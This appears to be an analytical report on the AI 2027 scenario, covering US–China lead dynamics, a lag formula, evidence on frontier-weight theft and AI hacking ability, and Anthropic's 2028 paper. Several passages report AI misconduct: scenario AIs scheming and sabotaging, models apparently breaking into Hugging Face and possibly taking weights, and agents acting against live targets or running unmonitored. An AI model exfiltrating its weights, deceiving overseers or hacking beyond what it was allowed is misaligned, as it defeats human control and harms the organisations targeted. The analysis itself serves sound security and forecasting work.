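In November, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five largest American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%. The other American-held compute, 20% of the world's total, sits in small clusters or runs critical services.

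In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has lost its lead by December, as opponents of a pause had predicted, and DeepCent's AIs are about as capable as its own. But OpenBrain has five times as much compute, which matters more than it used to. Brilliant researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, but AIs now do all the research on both sides. American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them also slow DeepCent by about 25%.

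China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. They reach no agreement because neither government wants to look weak and neither trusts the technology for checking compliance. Washington tightens its export controls and requires chips to carry location tracking.

In January 2028, OpenBrain's next model, Safer-2, is aligned and roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so changing to a safer design has set the company back about three months. DeepCent now faces the choice that OpenBrain faced in the autumn. It suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling behind. The Chinese leadership settles for a quick alignment method that looks promising but fails.

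In February, OpenBrain has Safer-3, with a multiplier of 200, against 150 for DeepCent's model. Sabotage now slows China by 40%. Safer-3 tells the President he can hold back and let China win, race for a decisive advantage, or make a deal, and he chooses to race. Two months later, OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far more capable than any human in every field. Some of the alignment researchers beg for more time to check it, because they will get only one chance. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The same argument had been rejected in October, but this time the AI turns out to be safe.

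The race ends in July 2028 with a deal between the AIs. DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and would betray it if offered enough in return. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to each side's power, so the American side gets most of them. They also write a public treaty that gives both governments nearly everything they want. Both countries start replacing their chips with ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the treaty, and the threat of war fades.

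In 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup leads to elections, and countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is plainly controlled by the United States. The Oversight Committee still controls the AIs, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether its members hand that power back to elected institutions or keep it.

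## How much of the gap does one theft close, and for how long?

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain before it steals Agent-2, and two months behind in August 2027, six months after the theft. Dean gives multipliers for both companies over that period, which are enough to calculate what the lag should be. None of the three scenarios contains a formula for the lag, so the formula below and all calculations made with it are this report's own.

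### A formula for the lag

The leader's multiplier is m_L and the follower's is m_F. The lag, τ (tau), is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. A theft sets τ close to zero because the follower then has the leader's current model.

Over the next day, the follower makes m_F days of human-pace progress. The leader covered the same ground earlier, at the speed it had then, which was m_L(t − τ). So in one day the follower works through m_F(t) / m_L(t − τ) days of the leader's history, while the leader adds one more day to that history. The lag changes by the difference:

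dτ/dt = 1 − m_F(t) / m_L(t − τ)

The formula compares the follower's speed now with the leader's speed when the leader was at the same level. If the leader has a multiplier of 20 today and had 10 two months ago, a follower that is two months behind with a multiplier of 10 stays two months behind, even though it is half as fast as the leader. The lag grows by at most one month per month, which happens only if the follower stops completely.

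In the simplest case, neither multiplier changes. Suppose the leader progresses at 10 times human pace and the follower at 5 times, and the theft puts them level. A year later, the leader has made 120 months of human-pace progress and the follower 60. The leader reached 60 after six months, so the follower is six months behind. If it was also six months behind before the theft, the gap has returned to its original size within a year.

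The table shows the same calculation for other speeds. The 80%, 40% and 20% rows use the ratios between Dean's multipliers for DeepCent and OpenBrain in April, August and December 2027, respectively.

| Follower's speed as a share of the leader's | Growth of the lag per month | Time until two months behind | Time until six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 months | 10 months | 30 months |
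| 50% | 0.5 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 40% | 0.6 months | 3.3 months | 10 months |
| 20% | 0.8 months | 2.5 months | 7.5 months |

The six months in the example is the lead the leader held in month six, since the follower reaches the level the leader had then at the end of the year. The lead at the end of the year is longer, because the follower is still 60 months of human-pace progress behind and, at a multiplier of 5, needs another 12 months to make up that progress. A leader deciding whether to pause needs this longer figure, which nobody can observe in advance.

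### When research keeps speeding up

With constant multipliers, the lag grows for as long as the follower is slower. If the multipliers are growing, the lag can level off. For example, if the leader's multiplier doubles at regular intervals and the follower always runs at half the leader's current speed, the follower is always as fast as the leader was one doubling time earlier. The lag then stops changing once it equals one doubling time. A follower at a quarter of the leader's speed settles two doubling times behind.

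The lag moves toward this resting value whether it starts above or below it, and the difference roughly halves in each doubling time. A theft that moved the follower forward without speeding up its research would therefore have little effect on the lag after a few doubling times.

In Dean's figures, OpenBrain's multiplier grows from 5 to 25 between April and August, doubling about every 1.7 months. At DeepCent's August speed of 40% of OpenBrain's, the lag would settle at about 2.3 months. Between August and December, OpenBrain's multiplier doubles about every three weeks, so the lag would settle at about 1.7 months even though DeepCent falls to 20% of OpenBrain's speed.

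All of this assumes that the follower moves at a fixed fraction of the leader's current speed, but the lag depends heavily on why the follower is slower. DeepCent has half as many chips as OpenBrain. Suppose this made it half as fast at each capability level as OpenBrain had been at that level. The lag would then grow by half a month every month, however fast both companies accelerated. Starting from zero in February, DeepCent would be three months behind in August and five months behind in December. Dean's multipliers imply a smaller lag, because DeepCent's is 10 in August and OpenBrain's was 10 in June.

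### Does *AI 2027* agree with its own supplement?

The numbers fit well up to August. Suppose the two companies are level at the start of April, when OpenBrain's multiplier is 5 and DeepCent's is 4. Dean gives no values for the months between April and August, but filling them in with either steady percentage growth or a straight line gives DeepCent 26 to 28 months of human-pace progress by August. OpenBrain reaches that total about two and a half to three months after the start of April, so DeepCent is 1.2 to 1.5 months behind in August.

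*AI 2027* puts DeepCent's August lag behind OpenBrain at two months, longer than an estimate that assumes the two are level in April. One reason for the difference is that DeepCent needs about a month after the theft to get Agent-2 running efficiently. Starting DeepCent a month behind raises the estimated lag to 1.5 to 1.8 months.

DeepCent also has fewer chips, so to match a model that OpenBrain trained with twice the compute, it needs algorithms that are twice as efficient. At the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, human researchers would need about eight months to develop them. Adding those eight months of work to DeepCent's task, along with the one-month delay, gives a lag of a little over two months.

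The theft closed a gap of about 13 months of human-pace progress, but half a year later the gap is larger than before. DeepCent was six months behind before the theft, when OpenBrain's multiplier was between about 1.7 and 3. In August it is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier over those two months ranged from 10 to 25, so the lag amounts to about 33 months of human-pace progress. DeepCent can also catch up much faster than it could before the theft.

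The autumn leads in *AI 2027* are harder to reconcile with the table, which starts from the stated two months in August and adds up both companies' progress from there. DeepCent is still two months behind in October and, in the race ending, three months behind in November.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Lag in *AI 2027* | Lag from the multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
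| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2 months | 1.2 to 1.5 months, plus any starting delay |
| November 2027 | 250 | About 95 (interpolated) | 3 months | 1.2 to 1.5 months |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | – | 1.1 to 1.6 months |

The November figure of 250 is Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier for the type of AI that OpenBrain reaches that month. They estimate a median of about 19 years, with a huge range, for human researchers to get there from what OpenBrain has in August. Adding up OpenBrain's monthly multipliers over the same period gives almost 20 years, so the interpolation is at least in line with their forecast.

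DeepCent reaches a multiplier of 200 in December, about five weeks after OpenBrain. OpenBrain's multiplier is 70 in October and 250 in November, so it passes 200 in late October. Using only its September value of 50 and its December value of 1,000, and assuming steady growth between them, would put the gap at about 1.6 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain 2,000 in December where Dean gives 1,000, but this doesn't change the five-week estimate, because OpenBrain passes 200 before November either way.

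### Is the mismatch a real one?

Some of the increase from two months in October to three in November is probably rounding. Exact figures would mean that DeepCent made no progress for a month, which doesn't happen in the story. If the true lag is 2.4 months when the committee hears "two months" in early October, and 2.6 at the end of November, both statements are fair. But the supplement's lag drops below two months and stays there, without even a slow rise.

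Correcting for a difference in the companies' speeds without AI could roughly explain the three-month lag in November, but it would contradict the speeds that *AI 2027* gives for August. Each multiplier compares a company with itself without AI, and a Chinese company with fewer chips might be slower than OpenBrain even if neither used AI. If DeepCent's unassisted speed were half of OpenBrain's, its multiplier of 200 would equal 100 on OpenBrain's scale. The November lag would then be about 2.3 months, which could just about be defended as "three". The same correction would put DeepCent at a fifth of OpenBrain's speed in August, but the scenario has it moving at half OpenBrain's speed that month, with the shortage of chips already counted.

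Dean's multipliers already include the effects of sabotage. Without it, DeepCent's December multiplier would be higher and its lag shorter. Dean also seems to have made a mistake in a footnote, which puts OpenBrain's August multiplier at 27.78 if China had not interfered. That implies a 10% slowdown, but 10% is his figure for the effect of American attacks on DeepCent. His figure for attacks on OpenBrain is 3%, which would make the multiplier about 25.8.

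Dean cites a poll that asked ten security specialists how much better American hacking AI would have to be for sabotage to add a month to the American lead within three months. They answered about 23 times better, measured by the length of hacking task each side's AI can handle. By Dean's figures, the American advantage is 4 times in August and 50 times in December. Sabotage could therefore add a month to the lead by the end of the year or soon after, but November would be early for that.

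The inconsistency of a month or two is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% range of May 2027 to 2034 for the milestone that OpenBrain reaches in November. But the inconsistency still affects how one reads the story. When OpenBrain's leaders ask why they should stop while they are winning, they are thinking of a lead that has grown from two months to three. By the supplement's numbers, their lead has shrunk since August in calendar time, but it has grown from under three years to about 13 in human-pace progress.

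### What the formula leaves out

The formula accounts for compute only through the multipliers. They capture how DeepCent's smaller share of chips slows its research, but not how it limits the size of the model DeepCent can train with what it learns. The eight months of extra algorithmic work used above is a rough estimate of what it would take to make up for that limit. DeepCent would need a bit over three weeks to do that work at its August speed, and about a day at its December speed. This assumes that researchers can keep using better algorithms to make up for fewer chips indefinitely, which becomes less plausible the further they push it.

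The time a thief needs to put a stolen model to work matters less if research is accelerating. A one-month delay in April adds only about a week to DeepCent's lag in August. With constant and equal multipliers, it would add the full month.

The formula also ignores secrets that leak after the theft, which move the follower forward without any research of its own. Dean estimates that in December 2026 about 2,000 OpenBrain employees have broad access to its algorithmic secrets and 20 of them are passing some to China. The estimate falls to 3 out of 300 by April 2027 and 1 out of 200 by August.

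Late leaks can be worth a lot. At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes 25 months of human-pace progress in a month, and a spy who passed on a tenth of the value of that progress would save DeepCent about a week of its own research. So the true lag up to August should be a little shorter than the formula gives. The formula diverges from the story after August, even though it should fit better then because OpenBrain has no more spies.

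Finally, progress may reach a limit. In September, OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress every week, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect it to reach the limits of Agent-4's design soon. If the leader spends a month near such a limit, it gains little that month, and a follower one month behind is nearly as capable.

### Why does China steal only once?

A second theft would cut the lag to almost zero again. The doves in Beijing suggest getting people inside a data centre, but DeepCent never steals Agent-3 or Agent-4.

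While writing AI 2027, the team thought it was a toss-up whether China would steal weights a second time. They settled on a single theft for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the American security agencies could easily make another attempt much harder and much slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind for most of 2027, so it had less to gain from a second theft than from the first.

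The Agent-3 file is about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain has closed most of its fast outside connections, so an attack like the February one would need more than three months to copy it out. DeepCent is two months behind, so by then it would already have a better model of its own. A theft is worth attempting only if copying the model and setting it up take less time in total than the thief's lag.

The size of the file therefore matters a great deal. The 10 terabytes is for Agent-3 at full precision, meaning that its parameters are not rounded to save space. The thieves in February took a smaller version of Agent-2, copying 2.5 terabytes in 25 pieces of 100 gigabytes, each from a different server. Agent-2 has five trillion parameters, so that is half a byte per parameter, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe the numbers as half-precision, which would take two bytes each and fill 10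 terabytes. If Agent-3 could also be compressed to 2.5 terabytes, the three months would shrink to a little over three weeks. DeepCent could then get a model about five weeks ahead of its own, not counting the time to set it up.

A reviewer who commented on the scenario before its release later thought that China would probably have stolen the weights a second time. Developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and stronger compression looked possible, so upload limits would protect the weights less than the team had assumed.

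The reviewer also thought that China might not need to steal a later model's full weights. DeepCent already has Agent-2, and much of a later model's improvement may come from reinforcement learning on top of a similar base. If so, DeepCent could distil that improvement from the later model's outputs, which are far smaller than its weights. Dean doesn't model this route. It would help much only if reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain, and the reviewer was unsure of that because the large base models in *AI 2027* suggest otherwise.

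The case for a single theft also depends on the US government discovering the first one quickly, as it does in the scenario. The ten specialists in Dean's poll gave only a 47% chance that the government would discover a theft in 2027 within a month, and he adjusted this upwards because the government in the scenario is watching more closely. They gave a 33% chance of an urgent American effort to reach SL5 within six months of discovering a theft, which is partly why he allows 12 months. If nobody notices the first theft, OpenBrain has less reason to close its connections, and the same method might work on Agent-3.

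An attacker would have few chances to steal weights even if it met no extra resistance. OpenBrain has only three main models between January and December 2027, when Dean expects its weights to reach SL5, and each operation takes months to prepare. Stealing weights "more than once" therefore means stealing two or all three of these models.

A second theft, of OpenBrain's best model in August, would bring DeepCent level. But if DeepCent's multipliers afterwards stayed as Dean has them, the theft would shorten its December lag by less than a week, because the 33 months of human-pace progress it gained are small next to the roughly 250 it makes on its own between August and December. If the stolen model also doubled DeepCent's research speed throughout those months, its December lag would fall to between ten days and a little over three weeks. Most of the value of a late theft would come from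 the faster research, and DeepCent would still have to run the stolen model on half as many chips as OpenBrain.

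## What evidence supports the forecast that frontier weights will be stolen?

*AI 2027* puts the first theft of frontier weights in February 2027. In his supplement, Dean based this date on two small polls of people interested in AI security, a rate of spying taken from the Manhattan Project, and his own forecasts of how fast the labs' defences and AI's hacking skills would improve. The dates for some of those forecasts have passed. As of December 2026, no company or government has publicly reported a theft of frontier weights.

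### The November 2024 poll

On 16 November 2024, 27 of the roughly 30 participants in a scenario-planning session at an AI security workshop in Berkeley answered a short poll. Twenty-one (78%) agreed that a state actor "will most likely steal" frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78% is the share of participants who agreed, not the probability of a theft. Someone who put the chance at 55% would have agreed, and so would someone who put it at 95%. If the neutral participants meant 50% and the two who disagreed meant 20%, the average estimate would be about 52% if the other 21 all meant 55%, and about 83% if they all meant 95%.

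The sample is also small. If the 27 were a random sample of AI security specialists, the share of all specialists who agree could be anywhere from about 59% to 89%. But they had chosen to attend a workshop on securing AI, and people who think the worry is exaggerated have less reason to go. They probably also knew more than most people about how labs protect their models, and we can't tell from their answers how much this knowledge, rather than self-selection, affected the result. The poll is decent evidence that people close to the problem considered theft the normal outcome, but it can't support a numerical forecast.

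The statement was also much broader than the theft in *AI 2027*. It covered any state, any American company with a frontier model, and a period of about five years. If the poll is read as a 75% chance by the end of 2029, with the same risk every month, that risk is a little over 2% a month. The February 2027 date therefore comes from the plot, in which Agent-2 is the first model worth the risk and OpenBrain's defences are about to improve.

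Seventeen of the same 27 people agreed that no company would protect its weights to SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that the government could get a whole frontier project to SL5 within six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and spent more than $100 billion.

### The January 2025 poll

The second poll was even smaller, with ten people giving probabilities on a Zoom call on 23 January 2025. Dean reports the results to one decimal place. If the figures are averages, one person moving from 10% to 90% would shift a result by eight points. The group is too small to tell whether 41.5% and 46.9% really differ from each other or from 50%.

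Dean didn't copy these figures straight into the forecast. The table compares them with what he assumed.

| Question | Poll | Assumption in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Would Washington notice a theft of weights in 2027 within a month? | 46.9% | Yes, within four weeks |
| Would the Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, reach SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | OpenBrain's weights reach SL5 around the end of 2027 |
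| If Washington learned that China had stolen a strong hacking model, would it get security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | No, it takes about 12 months |

Stargate is OpenAI's giant data-centre project. In the first two rows, an event that the group thought slightly less likely than not happens in the scenario. Dean explains that the scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement than the real world may have, which is a fair reason to raise the numbers. A scenario also has to either include an event or leave it out. But the size of each adjustment is his own judgement, and the polls are not evidence for it.

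Both adjustments make American defences look better. Under the poll's unadjusted figures, Washington would more likely than not miss the theft for at least a month. So a reader who distrusts the adjustments should worry more about theft than *AI 2027* implies.

### A spy rate from the Manhattan Project

Dean assumes that in December 2024, five of the roughly 1,000 people with broad access to the leading American lab's secrets were passing them to China. He says this rate of 0.5% roughly matches the share of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important staff. He assumes the rate will rise to 1% by the end of 2026 because he expects governments to take more interest in AI.

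The starting figure comes from the wartime bomb project and uses no data from AI companies, so it could be too low or too high for them. That project was a secret military programme, while AI labs hire from all over the world and let researchers talk to one another fairly freely, which suggests a higher rate today. But some of the wartime spies were volunteers who sympathised with the Soviet Union, then an American ally, and China may find fewer people like that. The historical count is also a minimum, because it includes only spies who were later identified.

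For a rough comparison, the January group gave a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after screening. They gave 32% for a Chinese project. If each researcher's chance is independent, 51% works out to about 0.36% per person, which is not far from 0.5%, but both figures are guesses.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, made a more dramatic claim. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were inside both companies. He blames light vetting, which he had a chance to see for himself, but the article mentions no actual spy. His figure is also less alarming than Dean's because it implies a lower rate of spies. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance that 1,000 staff include at least one spy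 is above 99%, while a 90% chance needs a rate of only about 0.23%.

A spy can memorise secrets but not weights, so the spy rate is much better evidence about the theft of secrets than about the theft of weights.

### Have the labs' defences improved as forecast?

Dean rated OpenBrain's security and its best AI's hacking ability at several dates. The first three have passed or are passing now.

| OpenBrain in the forecast | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
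|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Security level for secrets | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| AI score on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| AI hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours |

The closest thing to a measurement of weight security is a *Financial Times* report from December 2026. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, it said security reviews had put both companies at or below level 3. The evidence is thin. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

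If she is right, Dean's 3.3 was slightly too optimistic, and today's labs are about as exposed as OpenBrain is when China robs it.

Anthropic's published rules also support the forecast. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic excluded three groups from ASL-3, the standard under which it protects its strongest models: state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) is supposed to cover insiders, and Dean thought insider risk kept OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in 2024. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

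Anthropic repeated the exclusions for sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers in its next risk report, in August. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company believes no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), points out in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry go further, calling for no significant risk from stolen weights even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

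In one respect the labs moved earlier than Dean expected. He saw little reason for them to tighten security in 2025 and thought limits on fast connections out of data centres would come in 2026. But Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, introduced in May 2025, already limited outgoing data and required two people to authorise certain access.

Those limits matter because the thieves in *AI 2027* copy 2.5 terabytes in under two hours, which takes almost 3 gigabits per second. OpenBrain closes most of its fast connections only after the theft. A lab that already limited outgoing traffic to well below that rate would prevent the theft as written, or stretch it over days, when somebody might notice. Anthropic hasn't published how tight its limits are, though, and according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted its caveats on six of its ten listed controls.

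The weights may also be stored on other companies' machines. Anthropic sells Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that an AI company's weights can be no safer than its cloud providers make them. Anthropic partly concedes this in its August report, saying that new computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security.

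Its August report gives two more reasons why weights could become harder to protect. Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. Labs are also restricting easier ways to access or copy their models, with stricter customer checks and measures against distillation. A rival that can no longer learn much from a model's answers has more reason to steal the weights.

Rosen says that stopping a state such as China from stealing weights would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening controls on suppliers and letting fewer employees near the weights. These measures could slow the development of new models, so a company that adopted them alone might fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The November 2024 group expected that companies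 would not reach SL5 by themselves, and so far none has claimed to have reached it.

The Greek news site Newsit reports in *OpenAI και Anthropic* that Anthropic responded to the criticism by accepting that it must invest more against advanced state threats, while OpenAI said it has several layers of protection, some of which use AI.

### What have thieves actually taken?

The known cases involve secrets, outputs or access, not frontier weights. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing from Google, took more than 500 documents about chip design, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. The talk also notes that most people regard Google as one of the leaders in security. Dean thought Google's protection of its weights might already have been at level 3 in 2024. Strong protection for a very large file of weights doesn't stop an employee from copying text.

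In July 2024, the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI had told its employees about the breach, but not the public.

The case closest to a leading model came in April 2026. Contractors working for Anthropic's data-labelling vendors obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, a model the company had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. They had access for about two weeks, although Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of finding out. The company says nobody accessed the weights. Anthropic reviewed the logs for signs of biological weapons work, but Mowshowitz worries more that someone used the model's answers for distillation. *US Agencies Warn China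 Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a September 2026 warning from American agencies that was also about distillation.

An AI could also take its own weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in an incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm by the end of 2026 that the AI agents had taken OpenAI weights. This is lower than the chance that it happened, because the forecast counts only a confirmed theft.

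People who expect frontier weights to be stolen mostly cite thefts outside AI. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with the F-35 fighter as an example of what motivated states can steal even when the owner has strong reasons to protect it. Such cases make it plausible that a state could steal weights, but they are weaker evidence of how often states would try. A state that can train a nearly equal model within months has less to gain from stealing one than it would from stealing an aircraft design that would take it a decade to match.

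### Can AI hack well enough to change the odds?

Dean measures AI hacking ability with a "hacking horizon". An AI with a horizon of five hours can do half of the hacking tasks that take a top team of five people five hours, at no greater cost. He links this to Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human team needed 25 hours for the hardest exercise. Competition exercises are tidier than real targets, and organisers choose ones that somebody can solve, so he assumes real tasks are five times harder. A perfect score on Cybench then corresponds to a horizon of about five hours.

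In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately provided. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the models took action against real targets in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious action, a model tried to compromise open-source software but picked the wrong target.

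AISI measured how often models overstepped, so its results can't be converted into a time horizon in hours. They do show models planning and carrying out several steps against live systems without a person directing each one. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence of ability. The broadcaster KQED reported more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and DW quotes the company's co-founder Clement Delangue, who had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Given this evidence, a five-hour horizon for December 2026 doesn't look too high and could be too low.

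The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the latest models continue a long trend rather than mark a sudden jump. Its main example is a software engineering benchmark on which researchers in early 2025 correctly predicted a rise from about 60% to about 87% in a year. This reading supports Dean's figures up to 2026, which also extend existing trends. That support doesn't carry over to his later figures, which rise from five hours in December 2026 to 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 that December, because he ties hacking ability to how fast AI speeds up research. No result from 2026 tests that link.

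Better hacking AI may help China, the thief in *AI 2027*, less than other attackers, because China already had the specialists. The larger change is in how many other groups could attempt a theft. RAND's security levels depend partly on how many skilled people an attacker has. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), based on misuse of Claude that the company caught, concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals. If that's right, a lab that can stop ten criminals today may not be able to stop the same ten with a better AI, so its security level would fall even if its defences stayed the same.

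Defenders can use the same AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. Dean tentatively expects this to favour defence from 2028, which is too late to prevent the theft in his forecast. At the end of 2026, he forecasts that China's hacking AI will be weaker than OpenBrain's, with a horizon of two hours compared with five hours. China's success in the story therefore relies more on spies and patience than on AI.

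### Would anyone know?

A successful theft could go undetected, so the lack of a known theft is limited evidence against the forecast. The Manhattan Project is a precedent. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945 and confessed only in 1950.

Recent cases suggest that serious incidents at AI companies can go unnoticed for months. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar wrote to the company that the earliest case, in April 2026, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. On another occasion, AI agents ran unmonitored on a cluster with what the company called very sensitive resources. Staff found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. These cases concern the company's own models, and monitoring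 for weight theft may be better, though a thief would also try harder to hide.

How much the lack of a publicly known theft should count depends on how many thefts would become public. Suppose again that in November 2024 the chance of a theft by the end of 2029 was 75%, with the risk spread evenly over that period. The chance that one had already happened by December 2026 would be about 42%. The lack of public reports lowers that to about 7% if nine in ten thefts would be public by now, 27% if half would be, and 37% if only a fifth would be. The January 2025 group gave Washington a 47% chance of noticing a theft within a month. Washington might not tell the public about a theft it noticed, so the share that becomes public could well be below half.

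The 42% is probably too high, because the weights of 2024 and 2025 were worth less to a thief than those of 2027 will be. That makes the lack of reported thefts even less surprising. The lack of reports also leaves most of the forecast intact. Even if we knew for certain that no weights had been stolen yet, the same monthly rate would imply about a 57% chance of a theft between now and the end of 2029.

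## Why does Anthropic's 2028 paper expect a lead of 12 to 24 months?

In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the length of the American lead depends on how many American chips Chinese labs can use and how freely they can train on the outputs of American models. Neither scenario includes the theft of a model.

In the paper's first scenario, Chinese chipmakers are still years behind because they can't buy the best manufacturing tools or get servicing for the ones they have. Well-funded enforcement makes it hard to smuggle chips into China or to use restricted chips in data centres abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American lab makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview was in April 2026, Chinese labs have nothing like it until 2029 or 2030.

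In the second version, Chinese chipmakers are still weak, but Chinese labs are only a few months behind. They got there by distilling American models, renting chips abroad, using American AI for their own research and buying chips that Washington chose to sell them. China then makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting AI faster, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap Chinese models in data centres around the world. Anthropic writes in the paper's introduction that Chinese labs might end up "even overtaking America", but this doesn't happen in the scenario.

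### From chips to a lead

According to Anthropic, most past gains in AI capability came from using more compute. Compute also leads to better algorithms, because a lab with more chips can run more experiments. As AI models take over more of the research, they need chips too, so Anthropic expects a lead in compute to produce a lead in algorithms. It says China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but thinks these won't help much without enough chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint.

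By this argument, Chinese labs should already be far behind. Anthropic says they aren't because they have access to American chips and models. They get the chips from smugglers or use them remotely in foreign data centres, and they distil the models and use them as research assistants. Distillation takes chips, so tighter chip controls would also make distillation harder.

Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, bigger enforcement budgets, a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and more information sharing between labs. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI. None of its recommendations is about the security of model weights.

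Anthropic estimates the current lead at "at least several months", though it calls such estimates uncertain, and says that acting now may make it possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It gives no calculation connecting the two figures. It also doesn't say how many months of progress China gains from smuggled chips, rented chips or distillation, or when in 2028 it expects the longer lead.

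The date in 2028 matters because a lead can grow by at most one month per month. Suppose the lead was six months when the paper came out in mid-May 2026, so that Chinese labs had caught up with the American models of mid-November 2025. A 24-month lead at the start of 2028 would mean that they had only reached the American models of January 2026, making about six weeks of progress in 19 months. A 12-month lead on the same date would mean they had moved at about 70% of the speed at which American labs had advanced from the same level. At the end of 2028, a 12-month lead would mean about 80% of that speed and a 24-month lead about 45%. Anthropic's range therefore implies anything from a moderate slowdown in China to a drastic one.

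### Do the chip figures hold up?

Anthropic says Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chris McGuire's report for the Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, gives the same figures, which combine the two companies' published plans with estimates of how many chips each will make. These are his high estimates for Huawei and assume it makes two million chips in 2026. His median estimates assume half as many and put Huawei under 3% in 2026 and at 1% in 2027, so Anthropic used the figures less favourable to its own argument.

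Epoch AI reached a similar result by modelling Huawei's supply of memory. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

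But the yearly output of two companies doesn't measure how much compute two countries have. China also has chips it bought before the controls, smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from a dozen smaller Chinese makers. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count them all in H100 equivalents.

| Source of compute | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
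| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

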